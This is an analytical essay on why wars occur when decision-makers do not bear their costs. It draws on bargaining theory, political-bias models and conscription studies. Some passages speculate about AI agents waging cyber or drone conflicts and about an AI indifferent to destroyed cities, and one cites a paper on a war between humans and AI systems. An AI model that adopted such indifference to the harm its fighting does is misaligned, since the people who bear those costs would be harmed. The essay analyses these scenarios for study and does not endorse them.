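# AI agents that do not bear the costs of the conflicts they wage

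## Why costly wars are a puzzle, and why it matters who pays

The bargaining model of war, a theory in political science and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. When two sides want the same thing, fighting over it would destroy part of what they value, so some peaceful division would leave both better off than a war. If that is right, peace is the normal outcome and each war needs a special explanation. The reasoning assumes that whoever decides to fight bears the costs of war, but often they do not. Kings and dictators, for example, have started wars in which other people died. AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, could come to make such decisions with no body, home or family to lose.

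War here means any contest that destroys something of value in order to settle who gets what. This includes cyber and economic attacks as well as fighting between armies.

### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle the form that most later work uses. He asked why two sides fight when both know beforehand that war is costly. Whatever division of territory or power the war ends in, they could have agreed on it beforehand and avoided the deaths and expense.

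Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B, whoever wins. On average, then, A can expect p − c_A from a war and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − c_A. B prefers any settlement that leaves B more than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as giving A less than p + c_B. Every division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B therefore beats war for both. These divisions are the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, which is exactly what the war would destroy. (The range stops at 0 and at 1, since nobody can receive less than nothing or more than everything.)

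If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.2, war is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to A and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B. A will accept any share above 0.4, and B will concede any share up to 0.8. If they settle at 0.6, in line with their chances in battle, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, and each is better off by the 0.2 it would have spent on fighting. If A were stronger, the range would shift upwards but stay the same width, which is set by the costs of war. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* makes the general point that such a range exists as long as war is costly, whatever the exact costs and odds.

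In the example, A and B both expect a net gain from war, 0.4 and 0.2, but both would still rather settle. An expected net gain therefore does not explain why countries fight, though it is a popular explanation. Fearon made the same objection to the claim that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them. Without a world government, nobody will stop a state from attacking, but that does not explain why the state would attack rather than accept a deal it likes better.

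This result rests on three assumptions. There is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The prize is divisible. And neither side enjoys gambling, meaning each likes a certain half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. A side that strictly prefers the certain half is risk-averse, and this widens the range. Fearon noted that if both sides are risk-averse, a range survives even when the leaders bear no costs for war. Suppose each side values a share x at the square root of x, p is 0.5, and fighting is free. War is then worth 0.5 to each side, the same as a certain quarter of the prize, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. Any division that gives A between 0.25 and 0.75 is therefore better than war for both. So it matters later whether an AI decision-maker is risk-averse. If it values each extra bit of the prize equally, only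 the costs of fighting would make it accept less than it expects to win by war.

Fearon measured the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. In this sense, two states that have little to win from each other face high costs even if a war would do little damage, and a decision-maker who wants the prize badly enough has low costs even when the war would be terrible.

### Why wars happen anyway

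One of the two explanations Fearon found most convincing is that each side has private information about its own strength or willingness to fight. The sides can't solve this by just telling each other, because a weak or reluctant side gains by pretending to be strong and eager, so neither can take the other's word.

The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer an agreement to war but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it. The usual case is a rising power. It can promise to stay moderate, but it will have an incentive to demand more once it is strong, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now.

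Indivisible prizes are a third possibility. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and if the prize cannot be split, perhaps no available settlement falls inside the range. Fearon thought this logically sound but rarely important, since states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or draw lots. He cited Mafia bosses who apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among their families. Robert Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems. That seems right for the lottery, at least, because a lottery for the throne would be better than a war if the loser could be trusted to accept the draw.

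All these explanations assume that both sides want to avoid the costs of war. They describe what keeps the two sides from reaching a deal that both would prefer to fighting. How strongly they prefer a deal depends on those costs, so it matters who bears them.

### Who pays

The model has one cost term, c, for each side, as though a country were a single person who decides, fights and bears the costs. Fearon listed the argument that leaders who go to war "enjoy its benefits but do not pay the costs" as a separate answer to the puzzle and set it aside, though he wrote in a footnote that he believed such mechanisms were very important empirically. He also wrote that it would be more accurate to call his subject rational explanations for war between unitary actors, but that this name was too cumbersome.

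The argument he set aside is an old one. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that citizens will be very cautious about declaring war if their consent is required, since they would have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who owns the state rather than being one of its citizens bears none of these burdens. He keeps his feasts, hunting and country houses during a war, so he can decide on it "as on a pleasure party" for trivial reasons and leave his diplomats to justify it.

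In modern terms, this is a gap between the total cost of war and the decision-maker's cost. The total cost, c, is everything a side loses by fighting, no matter who on that side suffers the loss. The decision-maker's cost, k, is the cost that the person, body or AI system deciding whether to fight takes into account, relative to the value it puts on the prize. Only k affects the decision, and for Kant's ruler k is tiny even though c is large.

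In the earlier example, p = 0.6 and a war's total cost to each side is 0.2. If the two rulers, who decide whether to fight, each count only a tenth of that cost, k is 0.02 for each, and the divisions they both prefer to war run only from 0.58 to 0.62. Their countries would still lose 0.2 each in a war, so any division between 0.4 and 0.8 would leave both countries better off than fighting.

Rulers who bear little of the cost of war still have a narrow range of deals that both would accept, and if nothing else is in the way they should settle somewhere near 0.6. But smaller problems can now prevent agreement, such as a disagreement about who would win. Suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.5. With costs of 0.2 each, A insists on at least 0.5 and B will concede up to 0.7, so there is a wide range of deals that both will accept. With costs of 0.02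 each, A insists on at least 0.68 and B will concede no more than 0.52, so there is no deal that both will accept, though their disagreement about the odds is the same as before.

In *Why We Fight*, the economist Christopher Blattman calls this problem "unchecked interests" and puts it first among five reasons for war. (The others are intangible incentives such as glory or revenge, uncertainty, misperceptions and commitment problems.) His main example is Vladimir Putin, an autocrat who can ignore most of the costs of a war because he does not answer to the people who bear them. Blattman extends the point to gang leaders in Chicago, who do not answer to the neighbourhoods that their shootings damage. In an interview with The Hub, he described it as what economists call an agency problem, in which a leader is supposed to act for the people (the "principal") but does not do what they want.

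Blattman's account contains two distinct mechanisms. A leader may ignore costs that fall on others, which lowers k. A leader may also gain something from the war itself that no settlement would provide. Blattman told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, about Liberian warlords who grew rich on diamonds and timber during the fighting. He also mentioned George Washington, whose pursuit of western land helped to set off the French and Indian War of the 1750s, though he did not offer this as the main cause of the American Revolution. These examples cannot establish how often private gain changes a leader's decision. Together, the two mechanisms can rule out a peaceful settlement. Suppose A's ruler would gain 0.1 privately from fighting. If both rulers count the full cost of 0.2, A's ruler insists on at least 0.5 and B will concede up to 0.8, so a deal is possible.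 If each counts only 0.02, A's ruler insists on at least 0.68 and B will concede only 0.62, so no deal is possible even when both know everything about each other. The next section discusses Jackson and Morelli's model of political bias, which compares a leader's share of the gains with the leader's share of what is at risk.

Human rulers usually suffer some of the harm from their wars. In the same interview, Blattman conceded that Putin himself bears a good deal of pain and risk. A ruler who loses a war may lose office or be killed, and he has to live in the country he has ruined.

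### Decision-makers that are not human

Some AI systems could have a far smaller stake than any ruler. There are three cases, and they work differently.

The first is the delegated agent. A government might authorise an AI agent to answer cyber attacks immediately, without waiting for a human to approve each step. If the agent strikes back and the other country retaliates, hospitals and banks could lose their computers. The government and its citizens would suffer all of this damage, and the agent none. The agent may still have instructions to take such damage into account, and if it follows them, its k can be as high as c, or higher. Bearing a cost means suffering it, while weighing a cost means counting it in the decision. Kant's ruler does neither, but a well-designed delegate might weigh costs that it never bears.

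An AI system that fights through expendable copies does take losses, but they are small. Suppose each drone in a fleet is flown by its own copy of one AI system. Shooting down a drone destroys the aircraft and ends one running copy, but the operator can start another from the same stored files, so the only part of the AI lost may be that copy's memory of the last few hours. By contrast, a soldier's death is permanent for the soldier, and the army has to recruit and train someone else.

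Finally, physical damage might not matter to the system at all. An AI system that cares only about keeping control of some funds, and that could run from computers in any of a dozen countries, has no reason of its own to mind if a city is destroyed. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper that applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities, notes that such systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. The paper uses this to explain a difficulty in limiting war, since two sides can agree to spare each other's cities only if both have cities. But it also affects the bargaining range, because the threat of bombing has little force against an opponent with nothing that it minds losing. The paper keeps the usual assumption that war is costly for both parties, with some reason. Even a system without cities uses up computers, money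 and time in a fight, so its k may be very low but not zero.

### Mutual transparency

AI systems might also have an advantage over human governments because others could inspect them. Mutual transparency means that each side can inspect and verify the other's strength, aims and decision procedure. If A can check what forces B has and how much B minds fighting, bluffing no longer works. A also has some reason to believe a promise it would otherwise discount if it can check how B will decide in future. Transparency therefore helps with both private information and commitment problems, the two main obstacles in Fearon's account.

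Game theorists have made the part about decision procedures precise. In a program game, each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other's text before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the dispute with p = 0.6 and costs of 0.2, both sides could submit the same program, which settles at 0.6 if the other program's text is identical to its own and fights otherwise. The two copies settle because their texts match. If A submits anything else, B's program fights, and A's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.4. B's would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 if B were the one to switch. Neither side has a reason to switch, so no court or world government has to enforce the settlement.

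In that example, the 0.2 that each side would lose by fighting deters both from switching. If each decision-maker would lose only 0.02, the penalty for switching is also 0.02. Inspection can show each side how little the other minds a war, but it does not make either of them mind it more. Would two sides that can see each other's strength, aims and decision procedures still keep the peace if neither decision-maker loses much by fighting?

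## Political bias: when a leader's gains and losses differ from the country's

A leader may ignore losses that other people suffer, and may also gain from a war that harms the country. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) combines the two in a single number, political bias, which is the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. A dictator who owns 1% of the country's wealth and would keep 3% of anything it conquered has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 has the same incentives as the country.

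They defined the leader as whoever has the deciding say, which in a democracy might be the median voter. They also counted gains other than money. A general may gain power through a war, and a president may find it easier to win re-election during one. They treated all such gains as a larger share of the spoils.

### When a leader wants war

In the model, war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, whoever wins. The winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. Let w_own be the wealth of the leader's country, w_other the wealth of the other country, and p the probability that the leader's country wins.

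If the leader holds a share a of the country's wealth, peace is worth a · w_own to him. By going to war he puts a · [C + (1 − p)G] · w_own at risk on average, because the country loses C for certain and a further G if it loses the war. In return he expects a share a′ of the spoils, worth a′ · p · G · w_other. He wants war if the second amount is larger than the first. Dividing both by a, and writing B for the bias a′/a, gives the condition:

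B · p · G · w_other > [C + (1 − p)G] · w_own

If the two countries are equally rich and equally likely to win, this simplifies to B > 1 + 2C/G. Suppose that each has wealth of 100, that C is 0.1 and that G is 0.4. A country that goes to war has an even chance of taking 40, so its expected gain is 20. It also loses 10 for certain and has an even chance of losing another 40, so its expected loss is 30. The leader therefore wants war only if his bias, B, is above 1.5, meaning that he gives gains more than 1.5 times the weight of losses.

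When war costs less, less bias is enough to cause it. If C were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall to 1.1, and it approaches 1 as C approaches zero.

An unbiased leader can want war too. If two countries are equally likely to win but one is richer, the poorer country has less to lose and more to win. With the same C and G, its leader would want to attack any country more than 1.5 times as rich, even with a bias of 1. Jackson and Morelli used this, together with bias, to explain why weak countries sometimes attack strong ones. But two unbiased leaders never both want war, because any spoils one country expects to win, the other expects to lose, and both have to pay for the fighting.

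Bias can also change over time. If the dictator with 1% of the wealth and 3% of the spoils wins a war on these terms, his country ends up with 130 and he owns about 1.6% of it, so his bias falls from 3 to about 1.9. Before the war, he would have attacked a country with wealth of 100 if his chance of winning was above 31%. Now that he has more to lose, it would have to be above 51%. In *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, Krainin and Slinkman (2017) extended the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time and found that war sometimes breaks out only after a substantial delay.

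### Buying peace

A leader who wants war may still agree to stay at peace in return for money, territory, trade concessions or control over seas. Jackson and Morelli assumed that a leader keeps the same share of such a transfer as he would of the spoils of war.

In the earlier example of two countries with wealth of 100, the expected spoils are 20 and the expected losses 30. A leader with bias B gives the losses only 1/B as much weight, so he will stay at peace for a payment of 20 − 30/B. An unbiased leader on the other side expects to lose 10 by fighting, so he will pay up to 10 to avoid it. A leader with a bias of 2 would settle for 5, and one with a bias of 3 would demand 10, the most the other side will pay. A leader with a bias of 4 would demand 12.5, so the countries would go to war even though it costs them 20 between them.

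If both leaders have a bias of 3, each demands 10 and neither will pay anything. No transfer between the countries can prevent this war, because neither leader wants to avoid it.

The more destructive a war would be, the more an unbiased country will pay a biased leader to avoid it. If C were 0.2 rather than 0.1, the unbiased leader would pay up to 20. The other leader, however biased, never demands quite that much, because 20 is the full value of the expected spoils and he gives at least some weight to the losses. Caution on one side can also offset bias on the other. Jackson and Morelli's equations imply that some payment will prevent the war whenever the product of the two biases is 1 or less, as when a leader with a bias of 3 faces one with a bias of 1/3.

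Two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war. A payment only moves wealth between the countries, while a war also destroys some, so peace leaves more to share. Jackson and Morelli offered this as a new explanation of the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely fight each other. If democratic leaders tend to be less biased than dictators, pairs of democracies will usually be able to avoid war through payments. On this account, the absence of bias keeps the peace, so two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still fight.

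All of this requires the side receiving the payment to keep its word. Suppose two countries with unbiased leaders have wealth of 1 and 10, each is equally likely to win a war, C is 0.1 and G is 0.2. The rich country is willing to pay up to 1.9 to avoid a war. But even if it pays the full 1.9, leaving the poor country with 2.9 and itself with 8.1, the poor country still gains by attacking. Paying more can even lead to war, because the payment may strengthen the country that receives it. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a transfer of 10 leads to war while a transfer of 8 prevents it, because the larger payment raises the attacker's chance of winning from about a half to three quarters.

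Jackson and Morelli assumed that both countries know each other's wealth and the odds of victory. The two leaders with a bias of 3 fight because each expects to gain more from war than from peace, not because either has misjudged anything. Better intelligence about the other side would not change that expectation.

### Zero cost and negative cost

The same idea fits into the simpler model in which two sides divide a prize worth 1. Suppose that a decision-maker weighs a share s of the country's cost of war, c, and a share g of the prize, and also gets a private gain b from the fighting itself. War is then worth g·p − s·c + b to this decision-maker, and a settlement that gives the country x is worth g·x. The two are equal when x = p − (s·c − b)/g. The decision-maker's cost is therefore:

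k = (s·c − b)/g

Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders* also treats a leader's personal costs and benefits as a change in the cost of war.

A small stake therefore does not by itself make a leader warlike. A citizen who bears a millionth of the cost of a war and would get a millionth of the prize has s = g. If b is also zero, then k equals c, and she has the same incentives as her country. The same is true in Jackson and Morelli's model, where only the ratio of the two shares matters. Kant's ruler is dangerous because his share of the prize is much larger than his share of the cost.

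If s falls towards zero while g stays the same and b is zero, k also falls towards zero. The bargaining range then narrows, as it did for the rulers who counted only a tenth of the cost, but does not disappear. If k is exactly zero on both sides, both decision-makers are indifferent between fighting and a settlement that matches the odds.

A decision-maker prefers war to a fair settlement only if its private gain from fighting exceeds the costs it counts, which makes k negative. Suppose A's leader counts a tenth of a cost of 0.2 and half of the prize, and privately gains 0.04 from the war. Then k_A = (0.02 − 0.04)/0.5 = −0.04. With p = 0.6, he insists on at least 0.64 of the prize.

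Even this need not lead to war. If k_B is 0.2, B's leader will concede up to 0.8, and any division between 0.64 and 0.8 suits them both. If k_B is 0.01, B's leader will concede only 0.61, and no division suits both. In general the width of the range is k_A + k_B. When both sides know everything, a settlement exists unless this sum is negative, or unless one side demands more than there is. (If p were 0.98 in this example, A's leader would insist on 1.02, and B could satisfy him only by adding something from outside the prize.)

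An AI agent that suffers nothing in a war, and gives no weight to what others suffer, has a k of zero. That leaves very little room for error in bargaining, but the agent has no reason to turn down a settlement that matches the odds of winning. It would have a reason only if its cost of war were negative, meaning that its goals included something that fighting provides and a settlement does not, such as damage to the enemy's computers for its own sake.

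In the simple model, a decision-maker gives the same value to a piece of the prize whether the country would win it or lose it. In Jackson and Morelli's model, bias reduces the weight a leader gives both to the damage and to the wealth the country would forfeit by losing. At even odds, a leader with a bias of 3 counts only a third of the 10 in certain damage, or 3.3, and leaves out two thirds of the 20 that the country can expect to forfeit, or 13.3. His cost of war is therefore 3.3 − 13.3 = −10, even though nobody has given him a separate prize for fighting, so he demands a payment of 10 for peace.

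Which model fits an AI agent would depend on how its operators set its goals. If they told it to secure as much territory as possible, it would value gains and losses equally, as in the simple model. If they rewarded it for capturing territory more than they penalised it for losing territory, it would have a bias above 1 in Jackson and Morelli's sense. It could then want a war from which its own side expects a net loss, even if it had no interest in fighting for its own sake.

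### Compensating those who gain from war

A country that would lose 0.2 from a war could pay its leader not to fight if he wants the war for a small private gain. In the example above, A's leader gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 from a settlement at 0.6 and expects 0.32 from war. A payment of 0.02 would change his mind, and B's leader, who would concede up to 0.61, would agree to the settlement.

Davis, in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, turned this into a general objection. In his model, war benefits one domestic group and peace benefits another, and the government may care more about the first. After the war or the settlement, it can move money between them. If it can do so without loss, it always chooses the peaceful deal, because that leaves more to share out, and then compensates those who would have profited from war. This holds no matter how much more the government cares about the group that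 gains from war. Bias causes wars only where such compensation is costly. In the example, the payment would stop being worthwhile for A's country if less than about a tenth of the money reached the leader.

Jackson and Morelli did not allow payments of this kind, but they accepted that wars would not occur if everyone involved could pay one another and keep their promises. Davis himself thought that costless transfers were probably the exception. Taxes waste some of what they raise, and a government that taxed soldiers' families to compensate arms manufacturers for a peace treaty would be deeply unpopular. There is also a commitment problem, since a leader could take the money and go to war later. So bias may still be harmful, but Davis's objection shows that it only partly explains a war. The rest of the explanation is whatever prevents the people who would suffer in the war from paying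 the leader to keep the peace.

### Bias combined with private information

Leaders with a low but positive k can always settle if they know each other's strength. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, studied what happens when they don't know this. In Liu's model, a leader values war at p − λc, where λ is positive and measures how much of the country's cost the leader counts. The leader gains nothing privately from war, so k is λc and is never negative.

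Liu considered a powerful mediator who wants to rule out war. She can propose a settlement and enforce it, but she has no money of her own to add. She would like to give more to a strong country than to a weak one, but only each leader knows how strong his country is. If nothing the leaders tell her can lead to war, the leader of a weak country risks nothing by claiming it is strong. She therefore has to offer each leader the same amount on average whatever he tells her, and it has to be enough to satisfy him if his country is as strong as it could be. Peace is certain only if the prize is large enough to give both leaders that much.

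In a simple version, each country is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong countries beat weak ones 80% of the time, and countries of equal strength have even odds. The leader of a strong country who does not know whether his opponent is strong puts his chance of winning at 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. If both countries are strong, both leaders make this estimate. With k = 0.2, each insists on at least 0.45 of the prize, and the mediator can satisfy both by dividing it equally. With k = 0.02, each insists on at least 0.63. Together they demand 1.26 of a prize worth 1, so the mediator cannot rule out war. The mediator can satisfy both leaders only if k is at least 0.15.

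Inspection would prevent this war, even though neither leader minds fighting much. If each leader could verify that the other country was also strong, both would put their chances of winning at 0.5. With k = 0.02, each would then insist on only 0.48, and they could agree on an equal division. Inspection could not prevent a war between two leaders with negative costs, who would fight even if they knew each other's strength.

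Liu's condition also implies that the uncertainty has to be about strength. If both sides know the odds and are unsure only how reluctant the other is to fight, their chances of winning still add up to 1. After each subtracts some positive cost of fighting, their demands add up to less than the whole prize, so the mediator can always meet them. Without a mediator, the two countries might still fail to settle, because one might make a tough demand in the hope that the other was reluctant to fight, and be wrong.

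Citizens can make peace easier if they have a say. Liu's full condition averages the value of war to the leader and to the citizens, weighted by their influence. In the example, suppose the citizens of each country bear the full cost of 0.2 and the leaders count only 0.02. If leaders and citizens have equal influence, the two countries together require 1.08 and war remains possible. If the leaders have a quarter of the influence, the total falls to 0.99 and the mediator can secure peace, provided each country can reward its leader at home for making the deal.

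Many political scientists have studied another domestic influence on leaders, audience costs, which are the political penalties a leader suffers for backing down in a crisis. Liu found that bias affects whether peace can be certain, but audience costs do not. Audience costs change how a leader and the citizens share the benefits of a settlement, whereas bias changes what the leader could get by refusing one.

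### Leaders with more to lose than their country

A leader can also be more cautious than the country. Jackson and Morelli noted that a politician who fears losing office after a defeat may give too much weight to the losses from war, which amounts to a bias below 1. In the formula for k, a personal loss from war is a negative b, which widens the bargaining range.

A leader who weighs 1% of the cost and 1% of the prize, in a country where c is 0.2 and p is 0.6, has a k of 0.2 if he has no personal stake. If staying in office is worth 0.01 to him, as much as his share of the whole prize, and he will lose office only if he loses a war, then fighting costs him an extra 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 on average. His k rises to 0.6, and he would be willing to give up the entire prize to avoid fighting.

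The same attachment to office can have the opposite effect when rivals are about to overthrow the leader and only a victory would save him. War then offers him an extra 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, and his k is −0.4, so he will refuse any settlement that gives his country less than the entire prize. A leader who expects to lose power anyway has little more to lose from a defeat. Political scientists call his choice to fight "gambling for resurrection".

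Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, found that leaders at higher risk of losing office were less likely to start international crises. In a later book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, they argued that leaders who expect to leave office through elections have much to lose from a conflict, while those who expect a coup or revolution have much to gain.

An AI agent with no office to protect would face neither pressure. Replacing the secure leader with such an agent would remove a strong personal reason for caution. If the agent still gave the country's costs and gains equal weight, k would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Replacing the desperate leader with the same agent would raise k from −0.4 to 0.2. The agent's effect on the likelihood of war therefore depends partly on which leader it replaces.

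## What happens when people who decide on war are shielded from its costs

If the decision-maker's own costs matter as much as the bargaining model implies, politicians who would suffer more from a war should be less willing to vote for it. This is hard to test because politicians who gain from war often also hold different opinions from those who don't. A senator who takes money from an arms manufacturer may vote for war because of the money, or the manufacturer may have chosen her because she already favoured war. A good test needs something that changes how much a politician would suffer from a war but is unrelated to her views.

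### Sons, daughters and the draft

*No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compares how members of the US Congress with sons and those with daughters voted on conscription, which applied only to men. Congress voted on it repeatedly during the two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. A member who voted for it risked sending a 22-year-old son to war, but not a 22-year-old daughter. The full sample covered 2,287 members and 140 votes from 1917 to 1974. The researchers used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft, and census records and obituaries to trace the members' children. The main comparison used 103 of the votes, since the other 37 would have changed the draft ages, which made it harder to say which parents stood to lose.

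Members with a draft-age son voted for conscription 56% of the time, compared with 63% for members who had only daughters of that age. Among members with the same number of sons and the same number of children, the gap was between 7 and 11 percentage points. For comparison, belonging to the president's party raised a member's support for conscription by about 11 points.

Members whose only son was just above the maximum draft age were 18.8 percentage points more likely to support conscription than members whose only son was just below it. The same comparison for daughters showed no difference. The 18.8-point gap may be larger than the gap between parents of sons and parents of daughters because a daughter's husband could also be drafted, which would have made some parents of daughters reluctant too.

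McGuirk and colleagues followed individual politicians over time and found that their support for conscription rose by about 12 points within a year of their youngest son passing the age limit for the draft. The draft was still as dangerous to other families, but it no longer threatened the politician's own sons. This is evidence against another explanation, that having a son at risk teaches politicians what war does to soldiers and leads them to oppose the draft for the sake of everyone's sons. Politicians who had changed their minds for that reason should still oppose the draft after their own sons became too old to serve.

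The risk to any one son was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimated that a man who registered for the draft had a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, though parents also had to worry about injuries. They calculated that if every member had had a son at risk, 30 of the 88 votes in favour of conscription would have gone the other way. These included a 1970 vote on ending the draft and a 1971 vote on leaving Southeast Asia. The calculation assumes that all members would have reacted as parents of draft-age sons did, and that party leaders would still have brought the same proposals to a vote.

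The study measured votes on conscription, not decisions to go to war, though conscription affects how many troops a country can send. On matters unrelated to the draft, members with draft-age sons were no less likely than the others to vote with well-known supporters of war. This makes it more likely that the draft itself explains the result, rather than a general dislike of war among parents of sons. But it also means a member could have protected his son by opposing the draft while supporting a war fought by volunteers.

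A personal stake can also make a politician more cautious than voters want. During the First World War, when conscription was relatively popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. This disadvantage had disappeared by the Cold War, when the draft was less popular. So giving a decision-maker a large personal stake in a war does not necessarily align his incentives with the country's. It may only make him too reluctant to go to war instead of too willing.

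Military experience might also make politicians more cautious. Responsible Statecraft (2020) describes a study of American uses of force between 1816 and 1992 by the political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi. The study found that the United States was less likely to start a war when veterans made up a larger share of Congress and the executive branch. But most veterans in government would not have to fight again, so the pattern may reflect what they had learned about war rather than any harm they expected to suffer. It may also reflect a country tired of fighting, since the share of veterans is highest after large wars.

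### Whether a draft restrains governments

A leader who depends on voters may have to consider costs that fall on them. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) ran a survey experiment that randomly varied the description of a war and compared people's answers. They found that conscription reduced Americans' support for war in several settings, and that people's concern for their own interests explained the effect. This counts against the view that a draft raises support by signalling that a war is important.

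The effect of being shielded from war's costs may differ between groups. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked Americans about defending South Korea. The prospect of bringing back the draft reduced support among Democrats but not among Republicans, and it reduced Democrats' support by less if the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally. Concern about the risk to themselves and their families does not easily explain, on its own, why Republicans did not react or why fairness mattered.

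Survey experiments also have a general weakness, which McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, call a problem of information equivalence. A detail meant to change one belief may also change others. Someone who reads that a war will require a draft may conclude that it will be long or is going badly, and oppose it for that reason.

Real casualties have a similar effect on opinion. *Losing on the Home Front*, a study of countries that sent troops to Afghanistan, found that casualties increased both news coverage of the conflict and public demand for withdrawal. When casualties occurred around the same time as a major sporting match, the conflict received less coverage and the effect on public opinion was much weaker.

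Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, examined 177 states between 1816 and 2011 and found that conscription did not make a country less likely to start a conflict. If anything, countries with conscription started more of them. He compared each country with itself at different times and used its recruitment policy from before each conflict, so that a draft introduced because of a conflict would not distort the result. These methods do not rule out other causes, since a country that feels threatened may be more likely both to draft soldiers and to attack first.

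The gap between opinion and behaviour may exist partly because most drafts reach few people. Margulies noted that Denmark conscripts only about 6.5% of the men in each age group. During the Vietnam War, more than 57% of eligible American men legally avoided military service, and some of the exemptions favoured families with political influence. He therefore also looked at the share of the population in the armed forces, which more directly measures how many families a war would affect. He found that armies were rarely large enough to change the effect of recruitment policy.

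Although a draft increases the burden of war on the public, it may also make war cheaper for the government, which can replace lost soldiers without persuading anyone to enlist. Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011), in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, found that volunteer armies suffered far fewer casualties than conscript armies. They regarded conscription as a wasteful way to raise an army, like other cases in which a government takes property instead of buying it.

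*Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War* presents a model in which a draft can make war more or less likely. In Warren's model, pure conscription leads to more war when a government needs only weak support to start one, while a volunteer army leads to more war when it needs strong support. This is plausible because a small ruling group can use a draft to send other people to fight, but a government that needs most of the public behind it will struggle to win that support if most families have someone at risk.

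### Borrowing and taxes

Governments can also hide the financial cost of a war by borrowing, so that people pay for it later instead of through a war tax during the fighting. Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017), in *Borrowing Support for War*, ran experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom and found that people supported a war less if a tax would pay for it. This held in both countries, across political parties and for different types of war.

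Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* reports that the study had more than 5,000 respondents and that a tax reduced support by 11% on average and by as much as 16% in some cases. Kreps gave the larger figure in the Niskanen Center's 2018 interview *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* and illustrated it with a fall in support from 50% to 35%. A drop that large could leave a government without majority support for a war.

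People may dislike new taxes, whatever the money is for. Kreps recalled that when her team asked Americans why they opposed a war tax, some asked whether a tax on walking or breathing would come next. To show that the cost of war itself matters, a study would have to find that a tax for some other purpose reduced support by less.

Leaders seem to expect the public to react this way. Kreps said Lyndon Johnson delayed a tax to pay for the Vietnam War because he feared it would weaken support for the war and draw attention to the cost of his social programmes. That tax was the last war tax the United States has had. *How Are America's Wars Financed*, in Texas National Security Review, describes how the government cut taxes during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and borrowed the money to fight them.

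The political scientist Matt DiGiuseppe, interviewed in the same programme, found that countries spent more on their armed forces when they could borrow more easily. He also said that countries with access to credit fought more often, but such countries may differ from others in many ways. Taxpayers eventually bear the cost of a war paid for by borrowing, but the experiments suggest that they give it less weight when deciding whether to support the war.

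### Replacing soldiers with equipment

A country can also reduce the burden of war on its voters by fighting with aircraft and artillery instead of large numbers of soldiers, and drones take this further. Caverley argued in *Democratic Militarism* that this can make the average voter in a democracy quite warlike. In an unequal country, a middle-income voter pays less than an equal share of taxes. Expensive weapons put fewer soldiers at risk, and richer people pay most of the bill. Where voters do not bear most of the burden, giving them a say may not restrain their government as Kant expected.

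The same incentive affects how a country fights. Suppose that a strategy using many soldiers has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 1 and costs the average voter 0.3. A strategy using heavy firepower has a 0.4 chance of winning and costs her 0.05. The first is worth 0.3 to her and the second 0.35, so she prefers the second even though it is more likely to fail. If both strategies cost the country as a whole 0.3, the firepower strategy is worth 0.1 to the country and the other is worth 0.3.

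Caverley (2009), in *The Myth of Military Myopia*, used this reasoning to explain why the United States relied so heavily on firepower in Vietnam, even though firepower was not very effective against an insurgency. The more common explanation is the bureaucracy and culture of the US military. Both explanations predict heavy use of firepower, so its use alone cannot show which is right. It would help to know whether civilian leaders chose the strategy because they thought voters would tolerate it.

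Caverley supported his wider argument with statistics on public opinion and international aggression, and with studies of the late Victorian British Empire, the Vietnam War and Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. But countries that can afford expensive weapons are usually rich and powerful, and may fight more often for that reason. The equipment also did not make these wars free of casualties. Caverley (2014) pointed out in the book's conclusion that more than 47,000 Americans died in combat in Vietnam.

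### What leaders lose by losing

Leaders may face prison, exile or death after losing a war, which can be far worse than what most members of Congress personally face. These penalties do not necessarily make leaders more careful to avoid war, because they follow from losing rather than from fighting. Once a war is going badly, they can also keep a leader from making peace.

In *War and Punishment* (2000), a book about how wars end, Hein Goemans argued that democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose only their office, while very repressive dictators can often hold on to power after a modest defeat. The leaders in the greatest danger are those in between, who have made enemies but are not strong enough to suppress them after a failure. They face severe punishment whether they lose by a little or by a lot, so once defeat looks likely they may take big risks in the hope of a victory that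 would save them.

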